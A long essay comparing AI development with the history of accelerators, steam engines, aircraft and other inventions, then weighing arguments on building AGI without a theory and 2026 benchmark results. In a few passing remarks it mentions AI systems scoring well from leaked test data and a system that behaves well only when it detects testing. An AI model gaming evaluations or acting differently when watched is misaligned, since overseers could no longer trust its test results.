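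Cockcroft and his colleague Ernest Walton did not fully trust the calculation, so they rebuilt their apparatus for a nominal 800,000 volts. On 14 April 1932 they split lithium with protons of 280,000 electronvolts, and later with protons of less than 150,000. They could have done the experiment at least a year earlier with the previous apparatus if they had believed the theory.

Cockcroft and Walton lacked a theory of the nucleus. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only weeks before their experiment, so while they were designing their machine, most physicists believed that nuclei contained protons and electrons. Nobody could explain what held a nucleus together.

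Having the machine did not guarantee the discoveries either. Lawrence's group had protons of more than a million electronvolts before they heard the news from Cambridge, but they lacked adequate instruments for detecting a split nucleus. In February 1934 Lawrence brought the laboratory a report that Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot had made ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them. His group had probably been doing the same thing for months without noticing, because their counter was on the same switch as the beam and went off with it. They changed the wiring and heard the counter clicking within half an hour.

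In 1933 Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron team at Berkeley got the mass of the neutron wrong. They were firing deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and every target gave off similar particles. They concluded that the deuterons were breaking up, and based their value for the mass on that. The particles actually came from heavy hydrogen that the beam had left in the targets. Anyone using AI to study intelligence faces a similar risk, since a network can do well on a test because the answers leaked into its training data.

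### A limit found on paper

The cyclotron formula assumes that an ion's mass stays the same, but according to relativity the mass grows with energy. In 1937 Hans Bethe and Maurice Rose of Cornell University worked out the effect. At 20 million electronvolts (20 MeV), a proton is about 2 per cent heavier, so each turn takes 2 per cent longer. After about 12 such turns, a proton that began at the peak of the voltage would arrive a quarter of a cycle late and get no push. A magnetic field that grew stronger towards the edge would keep the timing right, but Livingston's group had already found that the beam stays focused only if the field gets weaker.

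Bethe recalled in Web of Stories' *A paper on the orbits in a cyclotron* that the paper brought him furious letters from Berkeley, including one from Lawrence, who wrote that "there are many ways to skin a cat." Bethe put the limit for the cyclotrons of that time at about 20 MeV, or perhaps 50. Chadwick had estimated about 10 MeV for protons. Preuss's *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril* describes how Lawrence's group beat that figure by shaping their magnetic fields cleverly. The theorists had the right principle, but the builders could still raise the energy limit through better design.

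Lawrence planned to reach 100 MeV by putting 1.4 million volts across the gap. A particle would then need only about 36 turns, and might finish before it fell too far out of step with the accelerating voltage. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to fund the machine, with $1.15 million according to McMillan and $1.4 million according to Preuss. The war then stopped the work, so nobody knows whether the plan would have succeeded.

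By 1945 McMillan had found a better way. In *A history of the synchrotron*, he describes lying awake at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and realising that particles can keep themselves in step with the accelerating voltage. Suppose they cross the gap while the voltage is falling. A particle with too much energy is heavier, takes longer over its turn, arrives late and gets a smaller push. One with too little energy arrives early and gets a larger push. The particles therefore stay bunched, and operators can gradually lower the frequency to match the particles' growing mass as the bunch gains energy. McMillan called this phase stability. Vladimir Veksler had published the same idea in the Soviet Union more than a year before. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's booklet, *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, explains that fairly low voltages were now enough. Lawrence's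 group tested the principle on an old magnet and then redesigned his unfinished giant cyclotron around it.

Builders don't always use the available theory. L. H. Thomas proposed another solution soon after Bethe and Rose's paper, but the experimenters found it hard to understand and didn't use it for years.

AI researchers have mostly discovered their systems' limits by reaching them. In his interview with the Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas recalls that some people hoped a language model would acquire long-term memory if its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, became long enough. Nobody had an equation that could predict whether it would. Models can now take in roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*, but he says it has become clear that this isn't the same as long-term memory.

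### From accelerators to the Standard Model and back

Accelerators helped to produce the Standard Model. Physicists found the first pions and kaons in cosmic rays in 1947. After large accelerators arrived in the 1950s, physicists found new particles "almost day–by–day", according to *On the history of multi-particle production in high energy collisions* (2012), which puts the number of known particles of this kind at about 1,000. Their number suggested that they were not elementary. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig each proposed that a few kinds of quark could account for the pattern. Experiments at the Stanford accelerator later found point-like objects inside the proton, a discovery that *Phenomenology of the Higgs at the hadron colliders* (2011) dates to 1969.

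But theory sometimes came first. *From Atoms to Quarks and Beyond* dates the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak force to 1967, before experiments had found the new kind of weak interaction it predicted, or the W and Z particles. Theory also influenced the design of accelerators. Lawrence wanted to save money on the Bevatron, which opened at Berkeley in 1954, by reducing its planned energy. McMillan and another physicist, Wolfgang Panofsky, insisted on keeping it above about 6 billion electronvolts, because no collision below that energy could produce an antiproton. Experimenters found the antiproton at the Bevatron in 1955.

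The LHC is the extreme case. In 1977, theorists calculated that without a Higgs boson, the probability of certain collisions between W particles would grow with energy until it passed 100 per cent, which is impossible. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) explains that something new therefore had to appear below about 1.2 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and if it was a Higgs boson, its mass had to be below about 1 TeV. *Story of a journey* (2010) shows how this led to the size of the machine. A quark carries on average about a sixth of its proton's energy, so 1 TeV collisions between the particles inside the protons required protons of about 6 TeV, and the planners chose 7 TeV.

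Physicists call such an argument a no-lose theorem, because a powerful enough machine is certain to find something. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015) describes an earlier one, which guaranteed that experiments would find something beyond Enrico Fermi's original theory of the weak force. It set only an upper limit on the energy required, and the W particle turned up far below that limit. Physicists have had no unconditional guarantee since the discovery of the Higgs boson. The 2021 paper derives a new guarantee, but it holds only if the Higgs boson interacts with other particles differently than the Standard Model predicts. The planners of the next large collider are therefore more like an AI company, which spends more on a larger machine without being sure what it will find.

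### Where the comparison breaks down

Accelerator builders knew how their machines worked long before anyone could explain what physicists would discover with them. Much of their design knowledge came from a good explanatory theory of electricity and magnetism, but they had no such theory of the particles inside a nucleus. So although nobody would build an accelerator without a theory, the builders did not need the Standard Model.

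This makes the comparison less helpful to AI companies than it seems. Lawrence could calculate a proton's path without knowing what a proton consists of, and he could judge his machine by the energy of its beam. In AI, the machine is itself the thing to be explained. Engineers understand the chips and the rule for adjusting a network's connections, which is roughly like what Lawrence knew about magnets. But they can't calculate from this whether the trained network will be generally intelligent, which is how its success would be judged.

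Kelly hopes to learn about intelligence from AI, but language models and brains may also not share their principles, in which case experiments on one might reveal little about the other. Physicists don't have this problem, because a proton in an accelerator is the same as a proton in a rock, and what they learn in accelerators applies to ordinary matter.

### Steam engines

Agüera y Arcas prefers to compare AI with the steam engine, which was built before anyone had worked out the physics of heat. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) uses the same example to argue that practice can lead to theory. It adds that people built and improved ships for millennia before the equations of fluid motion appeared in the nineteenth century.

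Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but scientists had established in the previous century that air exerts pressure, and his engine depended on this. It turned about 1 per cent or less of the coal's energy into useful work.

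In the 1760s James Watt was repairing a model of a Newcomen engine and measured how much steam it used. Most of the steam was going into reheating the cylinder, which cold water cooled at every stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut the coal needed by well over half. He needed careful measurement to find the fault, but he didn't need a general theory.

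The theory began with Sadi Carnot in 1824. He showed that the best possible efficiency of any heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In the modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

1 − (temperature of the cold side)/(temperature of the hot side)

For steam at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 K (30 °C), this gives 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Raising the steam to 453 K, which requires about ten times atmospheric pressure, raises the limit to 33 per cent.

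Kelly's complaint that steam engines suffered from the lack of this theory is only partly right. The early engines were nowhere near 19 per cent efficiency, and badly fitting cylinders and wasted steam held them back. Engineers had been building high-pressure engines for over 20 years by 1824, so Carnot explained the advantage of something they were already doing. He got his result while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid.

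The theory proved more useful for engines that nobody had built yet. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's analysis in the 1890s, and by 1897 he had an engine with an efficiency of about 26 per cent, well above that of the steam engines of his day. If AI follows this pattern, a theory of intelligence would do little to speed up work on the next version of a familiar model, but it might lead researchers to a different kind of system that they would be slow to find by tinkering.

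### Aircraft

The Wright brothers, the usual example of building before theory, were unusually careful scientists. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. The standard formula for lift multiplied the wing's area, the square of its speed and a number for its shape by a constant, which engineers generally took to be 0.005 in the units of the time. The Wrights worked out that the constant should be about 0.0033, which alone reduces the predicted lift by a third. They then built a small wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 wing shapes. They derived empirical laws of lift from the results and used them to design a glider that flew well in 1902.

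In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times), Gautam Mukunda contrasts the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights'. Langley designed his aircraft to be stable without a pilot's help. The Wrights made bicycles, which stay up only because the rider keeps correcting them, and they built an aircraft that needed constant correction too. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight.

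Langley's small models had flown successfully for years. But doubling every dimension of an aircraft multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Mukunda concludes that the design didn't scale, though Langley blamed the launching gear. His case is a useful comparison for AI's scaling laws because he too extrapolated from small versions that worked.

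Theory was little help to either side. The mathematics of a frictionless fluid implied that a body moving steadily through it would feel no drag at all, but real fluids do exert drag. A workable theory of lift appeared only in the first years of the twentieth century, too late to guide the Wrights. *The Physics of Intelligence*, an essay by an aerospace engineer, says the physics of flight is "still actually quite mysterious". That seems exaggerated, since engineers can calculate the lift of an ordinary wing very well. But they still can't calculate turbulence exactly, and people fly safely anyway.

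### The quarrel about alchemy

AI researchers argued about this history in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize at their largest conference, said that machine learning had become alchemy because it relied on tricks that worked but nobody understood. Synced (2017) reports that the next day LeCun called the comparison "insulting" and "wrong". In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argues that devices have "almost always" preceded their theories. His examples are the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer, and he compares Rahimi's complaint to criticising Watt for not being Carnot.

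The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every machine comes after some relevant theory and before another, and whether it counts as built before its theory depends on which one is chosen. Radio came before information theory, which concerns how much information a message can carry, but Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s to test a prediction from Maxwell's equations. Alan Turing described a universal computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports a similar objection, that earlier engineering of this kind rested on natural science, whereas deep learning began with a metaphor about neurons.

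LeCun has a better argument from his own field, where he says researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they worked, because nobody could prove that their training would succeed. If so, insisting on theory has already delayed AI once. But Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, asks only for simple experiments and simple theorems that let people share what they have learned, and says that mathematics for its own sake won't help.

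### When theory came first

Builders could hardly have started on some machines, such as the atomic bomb, without a theory. Physicists discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and soon realised that the neutrons it releases could split others. They could therefore calculate that a bomb was possible, and roughly how it would work, years before anyone had enough uranium-235 to build one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one.

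Even so, they had no theory of the strong force that holds nuclei together, so they relied on measurements of how readily neutrons split uranium. Their predictions were poor when those measurements were poor. In 1940, for example, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls suggested that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, but the true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Theory was also a small part of the work. Mukunda cites a calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the project's budget, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

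The laser is a purer example of an invention that depended on theory. Einstein worked out in 1917 that light passing an energetic atom can make it release more light of exactly the same kind. For this to amplify a beam, more atoms must be in the higher energy state than in the lower one. In ruby at room temperature, only about one atom in 10³⁰ would naturally be in the higher state that a ruby laser uses. Someone shining lamps on crystals at random would have had little reason to aim for such an unnatural condition. Theodore Maiman aimed for it in 1960 because he knew from the theory that a laser required it.

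### When trying harder could not have worked

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) notes that the alchemists who tried to make gold apparently made many useful discoveries. But one element becomes another only when its nucleus changes. Chemical reactions supply a few electronvolts per atom, and even Cockcroft and Walton's lowest-energy protons had more than ten thousand times as much. The Nobel committee gave the two men their prize for "transmutation", and physicists at the LHC have since turned minute amounts of lead into gold. So the alchemists' goal was possible, but their method could never reach it, and they could not have learned this from any number of further experiments with furnaces.

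Alchemists also seemed to be making progress, because they could make metals that were yellow and shiny. An assayer could expose these as fakes, but the better ones passed a casual inspection. Critics of benchmarks similarly worry that a machine could seem more and more intelligent through methods that don't lead to intelligence. This worry is less persuasive than it was, because AI systems now do a lot of work that people would otherwise be paid to do, whereas fake gold never became useful as gold.

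Perpetual motion is a harsher case because the goal was impossible. Inventors kept proposing wheels that would turn forever, and each failure looked like a problem with friction or workmanship. In 1775, decades before physicists stated the law of conservation of energy, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining such proposals. It relied on the empirical law that these machines always fail. Conservation of energy later explained why, and also ruled out designs that nobody had thought of. But perpetual motion is a poor comparison for AGI, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible.

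### Remembering the winners

Lists like LeCun's have a selection effect. We remember telescopes and steam engines because they worked, and forget most of the projects without a theory that failed. Suppose people start 1,000 projects without a theory and 100 with one, and 5 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second succeed. A history of great inventions would then have 50 entries from the first group and 40 from the second. A reader could conclude that theory usually comes later, even though projects with a theory were eight times as likely to succeed.

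People also remember the theories that led to new technology better than the ones that haven't. They praise the atomic bomb and the laser but seldom mention that Bethe explained in 1939 how the Sun produces its energy, and no power station runs on fusion yet. Counting famous cases therefore doesn't show how much a theory improves the odds of success. It is more informative to ask why tinkering worked where it did.

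### When trial and error works

Trial and error works only when trials are cheap enough to repeat. The Wrights made hundreds of glides in 1902, and Lawrence's $1,000 grant would be about $20,000 today. Nobody could have found the right design for a uranium bomb by building hundreds. AI development has both cheap and expensive trials. Researchers can train small networks for very little and use them much as the Wrights used their wind tunnel, but the single large training run Kelly gives as an example costs $100 million. Scaling laws help researchers predict a large model's loss from smaller ones, but they are much less reliable for predicting particular abilities.

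Builders also need clear feedback. A mine owner could compare the coal an engine burned with the water it raised, and Livingston could see a needle move. Cryptography lacked such feedback, so tinkering served it badly, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares the field before its modern theory to alchemy. An enemy who breaks a cipher keeps quiet about it, so the designer assumes that the cipher is safe. Germany went on using its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while the Allies read many of the messages.

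Mukunda argues that AI is strongest where feedback is quick and unambiguous, as in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, and weaker where feedback is slow, as in curing cancer. The same seems true of the people who build AI. They can soon tell whether a new model writes better code, but they need much longer to find out whether it gives good career advice. Tests also won't expose a system that has learned to behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

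Progress also has to come in small steps that someone can recognise. Each improvement to the steam engine saved coal, which gave engineers a reason to continue in the same direction. Alchemists had no partial successes in making gold to guide them. AI development is more like the steam engine, because larger and better-trained networks have generally been more useful than earlier ones. That is good evidence that the method can go further, but it doesn't establish how far. Cyclotron energies were still climbing when Bethe and Rose showed that they faced a limit.

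Lastly, the builders and everyone else have to survive the failures. When Lawrence burned out a filament by running it too hot, his students replaced it. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, but each disaster was local, and engineers could examine the wreck and build stronger boilers. Physicists reviewed the possible dangers of the largest colliders before switching them on, since they could not rely on learning from a mistake. Most AI failures so far have been ones people can study and correct. It is much less clear that this will remain true of a system as capable as its makers, running in many copies at once. The Wrights practised close to the ground over soft sand because they expected to fall. AI companies can take similar precautions with small models and closed test environments, but these help only to the extent that large systems fail in the same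 ways as small ones.

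## Arguments for and against building AGI without a theory, and the record so far

Evolution is the closest precedent for building AGI without a theory. Unlike steam engines and aircraft, which are only analogies, it produced general intelligence itself, by trial and error and with nobody there to understand the process.

### The argument from evolution

Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before people managed it, and that the intelligence of animals should make us just as confident about building minds. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises:

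1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that people can probably build AGI without a theory. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object that our own existence doesn't reveal how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. It may evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is a more extreme version of the selection effect that makes us remember steam engines and forget failed inventions, because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have nobody to record the failure.

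Whether the objection succeeds depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in those rooms was 100 per cent if the coin landed heads and 1 per cent if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. On a rival view, existing at all is evidence that many people exist. Before learning your room number, you should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning it makes the two equally likely.

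If we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone who exists, the fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The rival view favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It treats our existence as overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would put people like us on 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets. That seems too strong a conclusion about biology to reach without studying any animals. The rival view also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we start by giving that idea any probability above zero.

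Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that the selection effect can't distort. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. We would exist whether or not these animals were intelligent, so their intelligence suggests that the step from a simple nervous system to an intelligent animal isn't extraordinarily hard. But nervous systems may have evolved only once, and no other surviving species has reached the human level, so the early and late steps could still have needed enormous luck.

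Engineers could also try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. At 1,000 operations per second per neuron, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³⁷ operations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ for cruder simulations to 10⁴⁴ for finer ones. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and even a machine a million times faster would be a billion times too slow for the lowest estimate. Engineers could leave out much of the evolutionary process, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

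The argument from evolution also depends on the assumption that engineers can solve the problems evolution solved. Someone with good enough evidence for that assumption would hardly need the argument.

Even if all these objections are right, a theory can't be strictly necessary, because general intelligence arose without anyone understanding it, however lucky that was. But that doesn't make it likely that a company with a limited budget can succeed without one.

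### Copying the brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives another argument for AI, by a route that doesn't obviously require a theory of intelligence. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. Someone might build one without understanding how the brain produces intelligence, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

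A simulation has to include the right details, and biologists can't yet do this even for a worm with 302 neurons. Chalmers himself reported that most neuroscientists thought the popular forecasts for simulating a human brain were too optimistic. He also thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040.

Steven Byrnes agrees that copying every detail is hopeless for now, but argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that it is also unnecessary. One of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in 1996. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting stray electromagnetic effects, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects brains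 to be full of such tricks. But a circuit with a complicated mechanism may still do something simple. Biologists can't yet fully explain the neurons that produce the rhythm of a crab's stomach, but Byrnes says he could program a rhythm in one line of code.

He applies this to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict events and choose rewarding actions. If a circuit there helps with that job, he thinks, people should be able to work out how and write a program that does the same. He even expects this to be easier than fully understanding a microscopic worm's nervous system, since a worm may have odd reflexes that are useful only once in several generations.

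A rhythm is a convenient example, though, because anyone can say exactly what it is. Nobody can yet specify the ability to invent new technology that precisely, and whether it has a simple specification is what's in dispute. Byrnes acknowledges that his optimism rests partly on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". His approach also still requires theory, because programmers would have to understand what the neocortex computes and why that is useful, which is the top level of understanding in Marr's scheme. So he is arguing that a modest theory of learning would be enough, without a complete theory of the brain.

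### Letting the machine learn it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested a way to build an intelligent machine without fully understanding how it works. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need some fifty years to write it. He proposed that they instead write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. Researchers would try one child machine after another, as evolution does, but faster, because they could often see why one had failed. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine.

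The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, but each time the general methods of search and learning worked better. Those methods improve with more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe the contents of minds and instead build systems that can discover things for themselves.

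But people had to invent those general methods, which contain assumptions about the world. The networks that first did well at recognising objects in photographs looked for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data. Sutton's examples are strong evidence against programming in a grandmaster's opinions about chess, but not against a theory of learning, which might help people find the next general method sooner. Sutton also doesn't think that today's language models follow his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people write and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

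In his reply to Ali Rahimi's charge of alchemy, Yann LeCun adds the historical premise that devices usually come before their theories, which holds only for a careful selection of theories. But the two men disagreed less than their language suggested. Rahimi was complaining about the problems caused by building things nobody understands, and his talk included a report from an engineer whose network had almost stopped working after someone changed the way a piece of software rounded numbers. LeCun didn't deny that understanding would be useful, but he worried about what would be lost by waiting for it.

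### Deutsch's skyscrapers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is certain that AGI is possible because he holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) he argues that nobody will build AGI without a philosophical advance, and he compares hoping to do so to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. He says that people are generally intelligent because they create new explanations, and that programmers can't program this ability until they can specify how it works, which nobody knows.

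Deutsch thinks more data can't make up for the lack of a theory. For most of his life, every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when they began with 20, and he expected to wait 17,000 years for the next year beginning with 19. He knew this because he understood how calendars work, and he couldn't have learned it by extrapolating from the calendars he had seen.

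Evolution is the obvious counterexample to Deutsch's claim that someone must specify creativity first, because it produced creative humans without a specification. Programmers don't specify grammar for a language model either. The model learns it from text, and it could learn how calendars work in the same way, since people have written about them. Deutsch could fairly answer that the model would be borrowing an explanation people had already created. His argument then depends on whether machines can create explanations of their own, which we can partly test. His skyscraper comparison also has a weakness, because a taller skyscraper is no better at flying, whereas larger networks have generally been better at the tasks people give them.

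### What a passed test proves

Roitblat doubts that tests can show whether a system is generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would pass them, but so might one that had memorised the answers or used a trick specific to the test. Inferring general intelligence from a pass is therefore the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In his example, knowing that the cookies are gone doesn't tell us who took them.

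Roitblat describes how this could happen with Chollet's grid puzzles. A company could generate all the grids that fit the puzzles' constraints, then pay people to pick out the sensible ones and label the rules that each could illustrate. A model trained on the labels would then only reproduce what people had worked out. He compares crediting such a model to praising a runner who was driven to within a few feet of the finish.

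Roitblat argues that the hardest part of many problems is finding the right way to look at them. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. This reasoning settles the question without a program having to try millions of arrangements, and it also applies to a much larger board. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that current models could repeat such insights from their training text but could not find one for a problem nobody had solved.

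Roitblat is right about the logic, but scientists rarely have deductive proof of a cause and instead rule out the alternatives. Keeping test questions secret makes memorisation a less likely explanation for success, and success on many unfamiliar kinds of problem makes it less likely that a separate trick explains each one. Roitblat himself recommends experiments to test whether an ability is general. His argument is more about recognising AGI than building it. If he is right, a company could build AGI without a theory but would have no way to be sure it had done so.

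### Is a computer the wrong kind of thing?

In *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation, Colin Hales accepts building AGI before explaining it, and points out that people cooked with fire long before they had a theory of combustion. But he objects to using computers to build it. He argues that a computed model of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated fire burns nothing and a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne. He would rather use the chip industry's materials to make artificial brain tissue, with electromagnetic fields like those around real neurons, and study it afterwards.

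But a simulated calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated chess player can win a real game. If intelligence means solving problems, a simulation of it seems to be intelligent too, though a simulation of consciousness may not be conscious. Chalmers avoids the question of consciousness by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

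Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They describe people as complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. They add that people live in "non-ergodic" surroundings, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past doesn't reveal the odds of what comes next. They reject the reply that computers can simulate any physical process. If they are right, even a theory of intelligence wouldn't help anyone build AGI.

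However, a machine could do a person's work without modeling a person exactly, just as an aircraft can fly through turbulence that engineers can't calculate. People also cope with unpredictable surroundings without exact models. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computable method can cope as well as people do, which is a much stronger claim than that people are hard to predict.

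### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-like or human-level intelligence in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with advantages no real engineer has. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory.

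The standard she has to meet is also low. Suppose 5 of 100 possible actions would be human-like in each situation, so random guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats 5 per cent, by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex.

The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a fast method for doing this would also give fast methods for a large class of hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, which would make Perfect-vs-Chance intractable.

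Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat this several times. If the best program did better than chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it didn't, they almost certainly wouldn't be. She would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method. They infer that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which fail to match human behaviour even approximately, however impressive they look.

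Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw in the proof, which is that it needs a method that can learn from any examples a fast program could generate, but Dr Ingenia has to learn only from human behaviour. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance look like human behaviour, so a method could succeed at Dr Ingenia's task and fail at Perfect-vs-Chance.

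Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers can already learn. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the mathematics stays the same, and we get a proof that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which they have been doing since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

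Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated procedures, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn them from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and a machine could learn from the steps they write down. A machine that sees only messages encrypted with a secret key will fail to predict them, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that failure. He claims only that the proof hasn't ruled out human-like AI, not that such AI is feasible.

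His reply seems decisive. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof rules out a method that could learn everything, but nobody needs such a method. The important questions are how much order there is in the things people do and whether a particular method can exploit it. A theory of intelligence would help answer them, but people can also find out by trying the method.

Van Rooij and colleagues also object to what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. This objection doesn't depend on the proof. It is a fair warning to anyone who shares Kelly's hope of learning about thought from AI, because a working machine could be as hard to understand as a brain.

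### Two tests that fell quickly

Many of these arguments imply that AI systems will fail at certain tasks, so the systems' record can be evidence against the arguments. Two difficult tests have the clearest history.

ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles. A system has to explore small games without instructions and work out the goal of each. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that people can solve all the games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. By its measurements, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, on games kept out of public view.

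Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize got the lower score with the standard harness, which makes different companies' models comparable, and the higher one with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Roitblat could count the extra 37 points as a human contribution, because people designed those features. It would be useful to know whether they help as much on tasks unlike these games.

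The other test, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are for different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

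Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising scores because developers train on leaked questions, optimise for particular tests, and use faulty tests. They have a point about some benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited also had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leaked answers raise scores, but faulty checks of this kind lower them.

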